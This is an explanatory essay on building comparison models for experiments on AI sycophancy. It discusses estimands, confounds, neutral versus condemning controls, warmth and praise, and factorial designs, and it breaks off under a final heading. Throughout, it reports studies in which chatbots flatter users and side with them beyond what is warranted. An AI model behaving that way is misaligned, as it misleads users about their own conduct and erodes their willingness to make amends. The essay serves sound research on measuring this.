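# Building non-sycophantic control models for experiments on how AI influences people

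## Why does a study of sycophancy need a specially built control model?

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter a user more than is warranted. To measure its effects on people, researchers have some participants talk to a sycophantic model and others to a different model, then compare the two groups' beliefs, intentions or moods. The result depends as much on the comparison model as on the sycophantic one.

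In an invented example, a man cancels dinner with his sister an hour beforehand because he is tired, and she calls him selfish. He asks a chatbot who was right. One model replies that he was right to look after himself and that his sister overreacted. Another replies that tiredness is a fair reason to stay home, but that his sister had already cooked when he cancelled and an apology would be easy. If people who get the agreeing reply come away more certain that they were right, the agreement may be the cause. But the other reply is also longer, brings up the sister's side, and suggests an action, and some readers will find it colder. Any of these differences could also affect how certain people feel.

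A control model is a comparison model that experimenters build to match the sycophantic model in everything except the target trait, the one property they want to vary. Here the target trait is sycophancy.

### What counts as sycophancy

The easiest form of sycophancy to define is agreement with a false claim. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) calls a reply sycophantic agreement when the model repeats a user's wrong answer, such as saying 5 because the user said 5 when the correct answer is 6. If the user is right, the same kind of reply is genuine agreement. Agreement alone therefore does not show sycophancy, and an experimenter needs some standard for what reply the case warranted.

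Quarrels seldom have a known correct answer, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied social sycophancy, which they define as affirming the user's actions, perspectives and self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you", the reply rejects the statement but validates the person. Across 11 models, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The Decoder described one of these posts, in which a person asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer was that the missing bins meant visitors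 should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o blamed only the park and called the intention to clean up "commendable".

Researchers have also counted praise as sycophancy, along with support for a user's political opinions. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which is whether the model adopts the user's position, from praise, which is how highly it rates the position, the work or the person. The least visible form of sycophancy is leaving the user's framing unquestioned. If the man in the example had asked only how to get his sister to apologise, a model that gave him five tactics would have accepted his account of the evening without saying so.

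These forms of sycophancy need not vary together. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* argues that agreement and praise are not a single behaviour. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for people who read or use chatbots, yields three factors (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement) that share a common core. Its respondents disliked the obsequiousness and liked the excitement, so a trial that varies all three at once could mix opposing effects. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) adds severity as a separate dimension, which corresponds to dose in an experiment. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophancy from hallucination, the production of content with no basis in fact, because a sycophantic reply can be entirely accurate. A control model that is only more truthful therefore differs in the wrong property, at least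 when the study is about endorsed actions.

### What random assignment identifies

A randomised experiment assigns each participant to a version by chance. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of social scientists, calls the versions treatment arms. Usually, though, people call the arm with the property under study the treatment and the arm it is compared with the control. Random assignment spreads age, temperament and the seriousness of people's quarrels roughly evenly across the arms, so a later difference between the groups reflects the difference between the versions, plus random noise.

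A confound is something that varies along with the treatment and also affects the outcome, so its effect can be mistaken for the treatment's. Randomisation removes confounds that come from differences between participants, but not those that come from differences between the models. Everyone in an arm gets the whole model, including its manner, knowledge and formatting habits as well as its readiness to agree.

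Two commercial assistants differ in all of these at once, so experimenters usually start from one model and alter it. They can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation and the user does not see. They can fine-tune the model, training it further on chosen examples to change its weights. Or they can steer it by adding a direction to its internal activations while it runs. All three methods can change more about the model than the experimenter intended.

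In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the wording of the two system prompts. One told the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People who talked to the approving version rated themselves more in the right, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to make amends, by 0.49 points. Both numbers compare a model that approves with one that condemns, and whether a control should condemn at all is a separate choice. The approving model's replies were also significantly less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest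 this may explain the weaker wish to make amends. It could equally be an off-target difference (a difference between the models other than the target trait), because a model can describe the other person's disappointment with sympathy and still tell the user they were right.

Whether that matters depends on the estimand, the exact quantity an experiment sets out to estimate, including the comparison it makes. "The effect of sycophancy" is too vague to be an estimand. A specific enough one is "the average change in certainty when people talk to this model rather than to a version that is equally long-winded, informed and friendly but does not side with them". A company deciding whether to replace one assistant with another may want the combined effect of all the differences between them. Comparing the two products directly is correct for that purpose, but it does not isolate the effect of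 the agreement.

### The measured difference, written out

Write a participant's outcome as Y(s, x). Here s is the target trait, 1 for a sycophantic model and 0 for one that is not, and x stands for everything else about the model: tone, length, information, accuracy, fluency. The sycophantic model has s = 1 and some bundle x₁. The control has s = 0 and a bundle x₀. No participant can have the same first conversation with both, so the trial compares group averages, and on average it measures

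Y(1, x₁) − Y(0, x₀).

The experimenter wanted Y(1, x) − Y(0, x), with the same x on both sides. Adding and subtracting Y(0, x₁) shows the gap between the two:

Y(1, x₁) − Y(0, x₀) = [Y(1, x₁) − Y(0, x₁)] + [Y(0, x₁) − Y(0, x₀)].

The left bracket is the effect of sycophancy when all other properties stay as they are in the sycophantic model. The right bracket involves no sycophancy and is the effect of changing those other properties. It is zero only if the other properties are the same in both models or if their differences don't affect the outcome.

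Some invented numbers may help. Suppose certainty runs from 0 to 100, agreement raises it by 4 points and coldness lowers it by 2.

| Average certainty (invented) | Warm model | Cold model |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 54 | 52 |
| Does not agree | 50 | 48 |

Suppose an experimenter compares a warm model that agrees with users to a control that was meant to differ only in agreeing less, but is also colder. Users' certainty is 54 in the first group and 48 in the second. Of that 6-point difference, 4 points come from agreement and 2 from coldness. Recruiting ten thousand more people would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the error. Unintended differences can also hide an effect. If the control were just as warm but gave fuller information, and the information raised certainty by 4 points, it would cancel the effect of agreement and the two groups would score the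 same.

The example is additive, meaning that agreement adds 4 points whatever the tone. Real effects may not be additive. Agreement from a cold model might have a larger effect, since it sounds less like politeness. If the 52 in the table were 55, agreement would add 4 points from a warm model and 7 from a cold one. The trial would still compare 54 with 48 and give a difference of 6, which is not the effect of agreement in either kind of model. An estimand therefore has to state the x at which it holds the model's other traits fixed, and the finding applies to models with that x.

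### What participants infer

Political scientists met this problem earlier, in experiments that change a few words in a description and measure how people react. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) describes how it arises through readers' beliefs. People told that a country is a democracy also revise their guesses about its location, wealth and alliances. If Z is the wording a person receives and B is that person's beliefs about background features, information equivalence requires B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every participant, so the wording may change only beliefs about the factor of interest. This follows from what econometricians call an exclusion restriction, the assumption that Z affects the outcome only through the belief it was meant to change. If that assumption fails, the measured effect need not bear any relation to the effect the researcher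 wanted to measure.

Dafoe and colleagues tested whether telling people that a country is a democracy also changes what they believe about its other features. They surveyed 3,080 Americans about a country on the verge of building a nuclear bomb. Half read that it was a democracy and half that it was not. The survey then asked about ten background features, such as religion, oil reserves and trade with the United States, as they had been ten years earlier, so that the regime type was unlikely to have caused them. In the basic version, the two groups' answers differed on all ten. Asking people to think of the situation in general terms did not help. Adding details about alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences on those features and closely related ones, though seldom to zero, and did not reduce them for religion or oil. The differences were smallest when chance decided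 the regime. In that version, a gunman shoots the president, who either dies, after which the army takes over, or survives, and the country remains a democracy. This limited the question to a certain kind of fragile state. People were less willing to attack a democracy under every design, so the main conclusion held.

Participants in a chatbot trial draw inferences too. Someone whose chatbot criticizes him may decide that it is stricter, better informed or more independent than most, and so give its words more weight. Such beliefs seem to affect the outcome, since Cheng and colleagues found in one of their experiments with written scenarios that sycophancy influenced people more when they saw the adviser as objective. Prompt writers can also use the remedy of adding details. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*,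 gave all their models identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. The survey results suggest, by analogy only, that such instructions will help most with the properties they name.

### What travels with the trait in the text

Off-target differences can affect readers even when readers infer nothing about the model. Extra information in a reply, for example, informs readers whatever they think of its source. Fong and Grimmer address this problem, which arises in the text itself, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023). A latent treatment is a property that researchers can change only by changing the text that carries it, such as negativity in a campaign advertisement or sycophancy in a reply. Fong and Grimmer write the outcome as Y(Z, B), where Z is the property the researcher has coded and B is everything else in the text that affects readers. Z and B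 correspond to s and x in Y(s, x).

They show that a simple difference between group averages gives the effect of Z under four assumptions:

- Each person responds only to the text he or she received.
- Chance, or something as good as chance, decided who received which text.
- Z and B together capture all that matters in the text, and every value of B occurs both with and without the treatment.
- Either Z and B are statistically independent, or B has no effect on the outcome.

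An ordinary survey experiment secures the first two by design. The last is harder to secure, as their worked example shows. Suppose half of all advertisements are about policy. After a policy advertisement, turnout is 50% without an attack on the opponent and 39% with one; after other advertisements, it is 40% and 35%. Attacks therefore lower turnout by 8 points on average. Now suppose that two-thirds of the advertisements without an attack are about policy, compared with a quarter of those with one. A researcher would then see average turnout of 46.7% without an attack and 36% with one, an apparent drop of 10.7 points, even though people were randomly assigned to advertisements.

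Fong and Grimmer call a design aliased when some other feature may change along with the treatment. They reviewed 51 articles that used text as a treatment in two leading political science journals. Of the 29 survey experiments, 66% had an aliased design and 97% used a single text per condition. Their remedy is to write many versions. In an experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong, they used 100 wordings of the argument that the United States had made a commitment and combined them with other arguments, giving 555,660 possible texts. When they later suspected that mentions of dates were contributing to the effect, they could code the dates and adjust for them. This lowered the estimated effect from 5.23 to 4.74 points on a 100-point scale in the original experiment, and from 2.68 to 2.54 in the replication.

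A chatbot produces a new text in every conversation, but having many versions is only a limited help. If a system prompt makes nearly all the control's replies colder, the arms will differ in coldness however many different replies there are. The second assumption is also doubtful, because the experimenter randomises the model but each participant shapes the text by what they type. An angry user may draw cooler replies from either model, so coldness in the transcript would partly reflect the user.

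An experimenter can also adjust for too much. Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for features that are consequences of the treatment. Their example is the tone of a negative advertisement, which they regard as part of what makes it negative. An experimenter studying sycophancy has to make the same kind of decision, especially about warmth, before assigning properties to s or x.

### When a model writes the texts

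Asking a language model to write both versions does not solve the problem by itself. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a model has learned which ideas occur together in real writing, so an instruction to change one may also change the others. When an open model writes a text, however, researchers can record its internal representation, the list of numbers from which it produced the words. Any confounds in the text must be encoded in those numbers. Researchers cannot adjust for the whole list because it also determines whether the treatment is present, which leaves no comparable texts with and without the treatment. Imai and Nakamura instead train a neural network to extract a smaller summary that predicts readers' responses beyond what the treatment explains, and they adjust for that summary.

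The method needs a model whose internals are open to inspection and settings under which a given internal state always yields the same text. Most importantly, it must be possible to change the treatment without changing the confounding features. In simulations with 4,000 politicians' biographies written by Llama 3, the method did well when the treatment was a military background, which is quite distinct from the confounds. When the treatment and confound were two overlapping topics, every method tested did poorly. On real ratings of candidates from 0 to 100, the method's estimate for a military background was +4.9 points, while two earlier methods gave −4.3 and +45.7 for the same data. This disagreement is a good reason to avoid confounding where possible rather than rely on statistical correction.

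Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about steering in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*. They write that steering is rarely "surgical" and tends to change features that correlate with the intended one. Adjusting for these changes using a numerical summary of the text is difficult because a detailed summary reveals the treatment, while a crude one misses confounds. They propose removing information about the treatment from the summary first, then adjusting for what remains.

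Both methods are designed for a single text and a single response to it, not for an eight-round conversation half written by the participant. Experimenters also can't access the internal representation of a model available only through a company's servers. All of these adjustments also need overlap, meaning that at each level of tone, length or information, some replies must be sycophantic and others not. If the control is cold in every conversation and the sycophantic model in none, the data contain no warm disagreement or cold agreement. No later calculation can supply these cases, so the experimenter has to make sure the trial will include them when building the control.

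## What should the control model do when a user states a view?

Suppose the man who cancelled dinner tells the chatbot that he thinks he was in the right. A sycophantic model agrees with him. An experimenter who wants to know what that agreement does can compare it with several things:

- A neutral control neither endorses nor opposes his view. It might describe how the evening looked to each of them and leave the verdict to him.
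- A challenging control questions or opposes his view, whatever the facts.
- A deployed assistant, meaning a model as the public meets it, answers as its ordinary training leads it to.
- In a no-AI control, he talks to no model and goes straight to the survey.
- A human adviser, such as a friend or a stranger, hears the story instead.

Each of these comparisons estimates a different effect. In the invented results below, the deployed assistant is the sycophantic arm. After people talk to it, their certainty that they were right averages 52 out of 100.

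| Control | Average certainty (invented) | Deployed assistant minus control | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 2 | What using the assistant does, compared with not using one |
| Neutral | 48 | 4 | What siding with the user does, compared with taking no side |
| Challenging | 44 | 8 | How far agreement and opposition leave people apart |

A paper could call any of these three differences "the effect of sycophancy", and each would correctly answer a different question. The 8-point difference includes 4 points from agreement and 4 from opposition. The 2-point difference combines a rise of 4 from agreement with a fall of 2 from discussing the matter with any model. If discussion lowered certainty by 4 instead, the deployed assistant and the no-AI control would both average 50, and comparing them would show no effect even though agreement still added 4 points.

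### A control that condemns

The live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues used a control model that challenged participants. It appeared in *Science* on 26 March 2026, according to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026). The experimenters recruited 1,713 people and screened out more than half, keeping those who remembered a conflict "very similar" to one of four examples, such as excluding someone or meddling in another person's business. They chose ambiguous, fairly minor disputes, partly so that people's beliefs could change. After the conversation, participants rated how right they had been. They also said whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves, and the average of these three answers measured their willingness to repair.

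Chance is an unlikely explanation for either result: the 95% interval around the 1.03-point difference in how right people felt is 0.81 to 1.26, and the one around the 0.49-point drop in willingness to repair is 0.22 to 0.75. The harder question is what produced them. Write A for the average rating after approval, C for the average after condemnation, and N for the average that a neutral model would have produced. Then

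A − C = (A − N) + (N − C).

The experiment measured A and C but had no arm for N, so we can't tell how much of the 1.03-point difference comes from approval and how much from condemnation. Approval could account for 0.1 points, 0.9 points, or even more than the full 1.03. If condemnation makes people defensive, they may leave that conversation surer of themselves than they would leave a neutral one, which would make N − C negative and A − N greater than 1.03. Comparing ratings from before and after the conversation would show which group had changed, but the change would combine the effect of the model's stance with the effect of discussing the quarrel at all.

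Cheng and colleagues used a prompt to make the model sycophantic because a prompt produces the behaviour consistently and lets others repeat the experiment. Their survey of 11 models had already shown that assistants affirm users without being told to. The approving version endorsed users' actions at rates comparable to those of commercial models, so it did not exaggerate the behaviour. They also describe the scenarios as ones in which a crowd had judged the user to be in the wrong, so some human opinion supports a model that finds fault.

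That last argument is weaker for the live chats. Participants brought their own quarrels, which resembled the examples but which no crowd had judged, and the prompt set the AI's verdict before they typed anything. Participants learned in the debriefing that the experiment had assigned the AI's stance and that it was not an actual judgment of them.

The check against commercial models also ties only one side of the comparison to real products. Myra Cheng, the lead researcher, told HealthDay that "by default, AI advice does not tell people that they're wrong", so the condemning model is unlike any common product. The experiment gives good evidence that a model's stance can change how people see their own conduct, but much less evidence about what would happen if a company made its assistant stop taking sides.

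The same limit applies to users' ratings. Participants rated the approving model's replies 0.46 points higher in quality and were 0.61 points more willing to use it again, but they were, in effect, comparing it with a model that called their behaviour morally unacceptable.

### Comparing a chat with no chat

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, raise another objection to this design. They argue that comparing a sycophantic model with an anti-sycophantic one adds to the evidence that people can engineer AI to persuade, but does not identify how talking to AI affects a decision compared with making it without AI. They say that other studies of sycophancy also often fail to compare a representative model with no AI.

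Their own experiment took place in March 2026 with 1,510 American adults. Each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists often study, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to split money between savings and a share fund, or how much tax a hypothetical person owes. For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to no chat, a baseline chatbot, or a more sycophantic chatbot. The baseline system prompt imitated consumer products like ChatGPT. The more sycophantic chatbot's prompt added only an instruction to help the participant "feel confident in the way they're leaning". After a chat of two and a half to four minutes, participants made their final choice.

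Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who began with opposite leanings. In the dictator game, for instance, some lean towards sending a substantial amount and others towards sending little or nothing. If sycophancy pushes people further the way they were already going, the gap between the two groups' final choices should widen. The change in the gap is the chat's effect on people leaning up minus its effect on people leaning down. For the baseline chat, in standard deviations (SD), that is

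−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216.

The chat lowered the choices of people leaning up and raised those of people leaning down, so the two groups moved closer together. The results below add the estimated changes to the gap without a chat.

| Arm | Gap between opposite-leaning people (SD) | Change from no chat (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | 1.03 | |
| Baseline chat | 0.81 | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic chat | 1.00 | −0.03 |

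Whether sycophantic AI brings people together or drives them apart depends on the control. The baseline assistant, though sycophantic, narrowed the gap by 0.22 SD compared with no chat. The more sycophantic chat widened it by 0.18 SD compared with the baseline assistant (p < 0.001), but did not differ detectably from no chat (p = 0.34). The 95% interval for that last comparison runs from about −0.10 to +0.04, so if the more sycophantic chat does drive people apart on average, the effect is small.

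Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% wrongly predicted that the baseline chatbot would widen the gap. One likely reason for their error is that a conversation provides information as well as agreement. On tasks with a correct answer, people's answers were 0.12 SD more accurate after the baseline chat than after no chat. In the notation Y(s, x), a no-AI control changes the target trait s along with nearly everything in x, including facts, arguments, time spent on the problem, and having someone to write to. Convergence was unrelated to how long people chatted or how many questions the chatbot asked, which is evidence against extra reflection as the explanation. That evidence is only correlational, because the experiment did not assign chat lengths.

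The no-AI comparison is still the right one for testing whether people would be better off without the assistant, because the information the assistant provides is part of that effect. But it is a poor measure of what agreement does, and the answer may not carry over from small economic decisions to family quarrels. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may entrench people more when the choice involves their identity.

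An off-topic conversation removes some of the extra differences between the control and the other groups. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes an experiment in which people discussed gun control with a sycophantic, disagreeable or unprompted chatbot, while a control group chatted with one about owning dogs and cats. Because the control group also used a chatbot, the experience of chatting cannot explain a difference between the groups. But it did not discuss gun control, so the comparison still includes the effect of discussing the subject.

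Comparing AI advice with human advice introduces other differences. A friend may know the sister, reply more slowly, or remember the last quarrel. Even with a stranger, the effect of who gives the advice can be confused with the effect of how they give it. In two experiments by Folk, Yu and Dunn with 801 people in total, participants shared good news with a supportive or less supportive partner, whom they believed to be either a chatbot or a human. Their feelings afterwards depended on how the partner responded, not on whether they thought it was human. In another of their experiments, people felt more connected after a supportive conversation with ChatGPT than after one with a less supportive human. An experimenter who ran only those two arms could easily credit AI with a benefit that came from support. Separating the two effects would require supportive and unsupportive versions of both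 the human and the chatbot.

### The unmodified assistant as a control

An ordinary assistant fails as a control if it already has the trait being studied, even though it needs no extra work and people really use it. Hall and Hart (2026) tested this case in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, which Lee (2026) describes in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. Each of 438 participants chose a relationship issue that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots: one that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default behaviour.

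People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and wrote longer replies that developed their thoughts further. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and this kind of mental effort. Researchers who compared only those two would have found little difference and might have concluded that validation hardly matters, even though both groups had received it.

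The experiment could still have missed a modest difference between the default and validating chatbots. If the three arms were equal in size, each had about 146 people, and the 95% interval around a difference between two of them would extend roughly 0.23 SD in either direction. The experiment also had no neutral arm, so it has the same problem as the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues. The gap between the default and challenging chatbots may have arisen because validation made people lazier or because challenge made them work harder.

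Conlon and Schwardmann's survey of other models suggests that the problem is general. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Each model, on average, offered more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. An experimenter could choose a less sycophantic product, but none of these models was free of sycophancy by this measure. A different product would also differ in tone and knowledge.

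Where the default model falls on the scale depends on the trait. PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* reports a trial of a warm, relational style in which the default chatbot performed much like the factual, non-relational version. The default would have made a reasonable low-warmth control there. Experimenters therefore have to measure the default on their own target trait before deciding which end of the scale it represents.

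### Adding sycophancy and removing it

If the ordinary assistant is already sycophantic, experimenters can make it more so or less so, and these are different experiments. Let f(s) be the average outcome at sycophancy level s, with everything else held fixed. Let 0 be the level of a model without sycophancy, d the deployed level and h a higher one. Adding sycophancy to the deployed model measures f(h) − f(d), and removing it measures f(d) − f(0), with both differences signed to show the effect of more sycophancy. These effects may differ even if the two changes in sycophancy are equally large. Perhaps the first signs of agreement have most of the effect and further praise adds little, or perhaps people ignore ordinary politeness and react only once the agreement becomes emphatic.

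Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment has arms at d and h but none at 0. According to a language model's count of the transcripts, 62% of the arguments the chatbot raised favoured the participant's leaning in the baseline chats, and 77% did in the more sycophantic chats. That rise of about 15 percentage points widened the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.18 SD, or 0.012 SD per point. If the relationship is linear, reducing the share from 62% to 50% would narrow the baseline gap by 0.14 SD, but no randomised arm tests that prediction.

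Their explanation of the results gives a reason to doubt the straight line. In their model, users know from experience that assistants flatter, and they discount what they hear by the amount of flattery they expect. A familiar level of sycophancy therefore has little effect on the average gap, while an unexpected increase still changes it. This fits their finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did. By the same logic, users would discount what a control model said even though it had stopped flattering them. They would mistake its honest support for politeness and end up less confident than its arguments justify, at least until they learned how it behaves. A short trial would include this misreading in its estimate of the effect of removing sycophancy.

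The distinction also helps to reconcile findings about what users want. In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred the sycophantic model to a condemning one. Conlon and Schwardmann added sycophancy to an ordinary assistant and found that people slightly preferred the assistant without it. On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. These findings can both be true if people dislike condemnation but already get about as much validation as they want. The tasks also differed, and someone deciding how much tax a stranger owes needs less sympathy than someone who has fallen out with a friend. Neither result shows whether users would miss the sycophancy if a company removed it.

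### Where is zero?

A non-sycophantic control model should agree with the user as much as the case warrants, since sycophancy is agreement beyond that. Giving as many arguments against the user's view as for it is a simpler standard, and an experimenter can check it by counting, but it fails when one side has a much stronger case. Someone who thinks he should not drive home after five beers does not need an equal number of reasons to drive. A model that gives them is withholding warranted agreement, which is the opposite error from sycophancy.

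Having the control model say nothing about the user's view is no safer, because a reply that leaves the user's framing unquestioned can still affirm it. Cheng and colleagues had an LLM judge (a language model that scores replies against a rubric) sort replies into four classes: explicit endorsement, explicit non-endorsement, implicit endorsement, and neutral or irrelevant. Checks against human annotators showed that the judge's distinction between the two explicit classes was highly reliable but its distinction between implicit endorsement and neutrality was not, so Cheng and colleagues left the latter two classes out of their main measure. Most replies from a neutral control would fall into those two classes, so an experimenter could easily believe a control is neutral when users think it agrees with them.

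When a question has a correct answer, accuracy gives a firmer baseline for zero sycophancy. The control agrees with users who are right and corrects those who are wrong, so how often it agrees depends on how often they are right. This works for the tax question, but not for most quarrels or for most of Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 tasks, which have no objectively correct decision.

When a user describes a quarrel, human opinion can stand in for the correct answer. In the vignette experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the non-sycophantic replies followed the verdict of Reddit users. On general requests for advice, humans affirmed the asker's actions 39% of the time, which gives a target rate for a control model. The model must also match human judgments case by case, because a model that affirmed 39% of users at random could be wrong about most of them. It also matters which humans provide the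 judgments. The human replies came from popular Reddit comments and professional columnists, and Cheng and colleagues caution that these probably reflect American norms. They used the replies to describe how much models affirm users, not to define how a model should behave.

A definition that needs no correct answer asks whether the verdict stays the same when the user's stated view is reversed. Let A and B be the two sides of a question, and define

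D = P(model favours A | user favours A) − P(model favours A | user favours B),

where P is the probability of the model's verdict given the user's view. If D is zero, the user's opinion has no influence on the verdict. A sycophantic model has a positive D. A model that always opposes the user has a negative D, and its verdict depends on the user's opinion just as much. If the man and his sister each wrote to the approving model from the live-chat experiment, it would tell both of them that they were right. The condemning model would tell both of them that they were wrong. By this definition, the experiment compared two models on opposite sides of zero.

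Conlon and Schwardmann measured something close to D by counting arguments instead of verdicts. The baseline chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for an option when the participant leaned towards that option than when they leaned away from it. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the difference was 59 points. Part of these differences could come from what participants typed. In the replies to fixed opening messages alone, which participants had not influenced, the difference was 23 points for the baseline chatbot and 66 points for the more sycophantic one.

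Reversal works better than balance when a fair account of a decision favours one option. Suppose a fair account contains eight points for A and two for B. A control that gives everyone these ten points has a D of zero by this count. Users leaning towards A hear 80% support for their view and users leaning towards B hear 20%, as the case warrants.

A model can satisfy this definition by answering "you both have a point" to everything, or by being consistently wrong. The definition also requires the facts to stay the same while the opinion changes. If the sister wrote in, she would mention the meal going cold and he would mention his week at work, and a good adviser might reasonably respond to the difference. Sometimes the stated view is itself a relevant fact. Someone who leans towards a savings account over a share fund may be revealing that losses would distress her, while someone who leans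 towards the fund may not mind them. A control that gave both the same recommendation would have a D of zero but would serve at least one of them badly.

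## Are warmth and praise confounds or part of sycophancy?

Researchers who have decided how the control responds to a user's view must still decide whether it should praise the user and whether it should be warm. A chatbot that sides with the man who cancelled dinner may also tell him that he has thought the matter through carefully, and that it is sorry he had such a tiring week. The first remark is praise. The second is warmth, a friendly and caring manner that passes no judgment on what he did. The control won't take his side, but it could still make either remark.

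### Two ways to draw the line

Some researchers treat praise and warmth as components of sycophancy. If they are right, a control model that is as warm and gives as much praise as the sycophantic one still delivers part of the treatment, and the trial will underestimate the effect. Ordinary usage supports this view. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* quotes five dictionaries, all of which define the word in terms of flattery or praise, not agreement. Du and colleagues argue that existing classifications of chatbot sycophancy, which sort it by the prompt, the topic or the correctness of the reply, overlook affective alignment, the way a model falls in with the user's feelings. Someone who returns to a chatbot every evening may want comfort more than opinions, and a trial that gives both groups equal comfort can't detect its effect.

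Other researchers see warmth, praise and sycophancy as separate traits, which an experimenter has to match or vary independently. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* reports that agreement and praise correspond to different directions in a model's activations, and that either can be strengthened or weakened without affecting the other. The two may also affect people differently. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Rathje and colleagues that separated validating language from one-sided facts. The validation mainly made people enjoy the chat and think well of the chatbot, while the one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme.

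Ye and colleagues also reviewed 70 papers and asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, compared with 1.34 for shifting to match the user's side in an interpersonal conflict. Deference that a model conveys only through its tone or by avoiding criticism averaged 0.21, so the experts as a group counted flattery as sycophantic but rated this subtler deference close to neutral. Individual experts disagreed a great deal. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 106.

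None of this establishes what an experimenter should hold constant. The survey records how researchers use a word, and the work on activations shows only that separating the traits is possible. Separating them can be difficult in practice, because fine-tuning a model to be warm, or steering it towards friendliness, also tends to make it more sycophantic.

### The estimand decides

Write the outcome as Y(a, p, w), where a is agreement with the user, p is unwarranted praise and w is warmth. Each is 1 if the model has the property and 0 if it does not, and everything else stays fixed. Researchers might reasonably want any of these three quantities:

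| Estimand | What it measures | What the control needs |
|---|---|---|
| Y(1, p, w) − Y(0, p, w) | What taking the user's side does | The same praise and the same warmth |
| Y(1, 1, w) − Y(0, 0, w) | What agreement and flattery do together | No flattery, the same warmth |
| Y(1, 1, 1) − Y(0, 0, 0) | What the whole agreeable manner does | No flattery, a plain tone |

Warmth is a confound for the first two estimands and part of the treatment for the third. Praise is a confound only for the first. A researcher who wants to know why people become surer of themselves needs the first estimand, while a company thinking of replacing an effusive assistant with a dry one needs the third.

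If sycophancy is agreement, validation or flattery beyond what the case warrants, the second estimand matches it best. Calling an essay brilliant is a claim that the essay may or may not support, while "Good evening, how can I help?" makes no such claim. Emotional support may or may not make one, because "that sounds like a hard week" acknowledges a feeling while "you have every right to be furious with her" endorses it. Ibrahim and colleagues drew a similar distinction when they defined sycophancy as active affirmation of users' views and reasoning. Under that definition, a compliment on someone's reasoning is part of the treatment, and friendliness is part of the tone that all their models shared.

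The first estimand also has a practical limit, because some praise endorses the user's position. A control that says "What a fair way to see it" has taken the user's side. An experimenter can match praise for the man's patience or his clear writing across the two models, but not praise for his position.

### Varying both at once

An experimenter who doesn't want to choose between treating warmth as a confound and treating it as part of sycophancy can vary agreement and warmth separately. In a 2×2 factorial design, the experimenter sets two levels of each and randomly assigns each participant to one of the four combinations. The outcome could be trust in the chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100.

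| Average trust (invented) | Warm | Plain | Warm minus plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 60 | 64 | −4 |
| Does not agree | 58 | 50 | +8 |
| Agrees minus does not | +2 | +14 | |

A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the levels of the other. Agreement raises trust by 2 points in a warm model and by 14 in a plain one, so its main effect is 8. Warmth lowers trust by 4 points when the model agrees and raises it by 8 when it does not, so its main effect is 2. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of agreement, 2 − 14 = −12, or equivalently between the two effects of warmth, −4 − 8 = −12. If the interaction were zero, agreement would have the same effect in either tone.

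A trial with only two arms, a warm model that agrees and a plain one that doesn't, would show a 10-point difference, the sum of the two main effects. It would not show that agreement hardly matters in a warm model.

The design estimates main effects efficiently because every participant contributes to both estimates. But with four equal groups, the interaction as calculated here has twice the standard error of a main effect, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many people.

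Published results need careful reading on this point. Researchers often fit the equation

Y = b₀ + b₁A + b₂W + b₃AW,

with A and W coded as 0 or 1. Then b₁ is the effect of agreement in the plain model (14 here), not the main effect (8). The effect in the warm model is b₁ + b₃, or 14 − 12 = 2.

### Reversing the verdict and keeping the style

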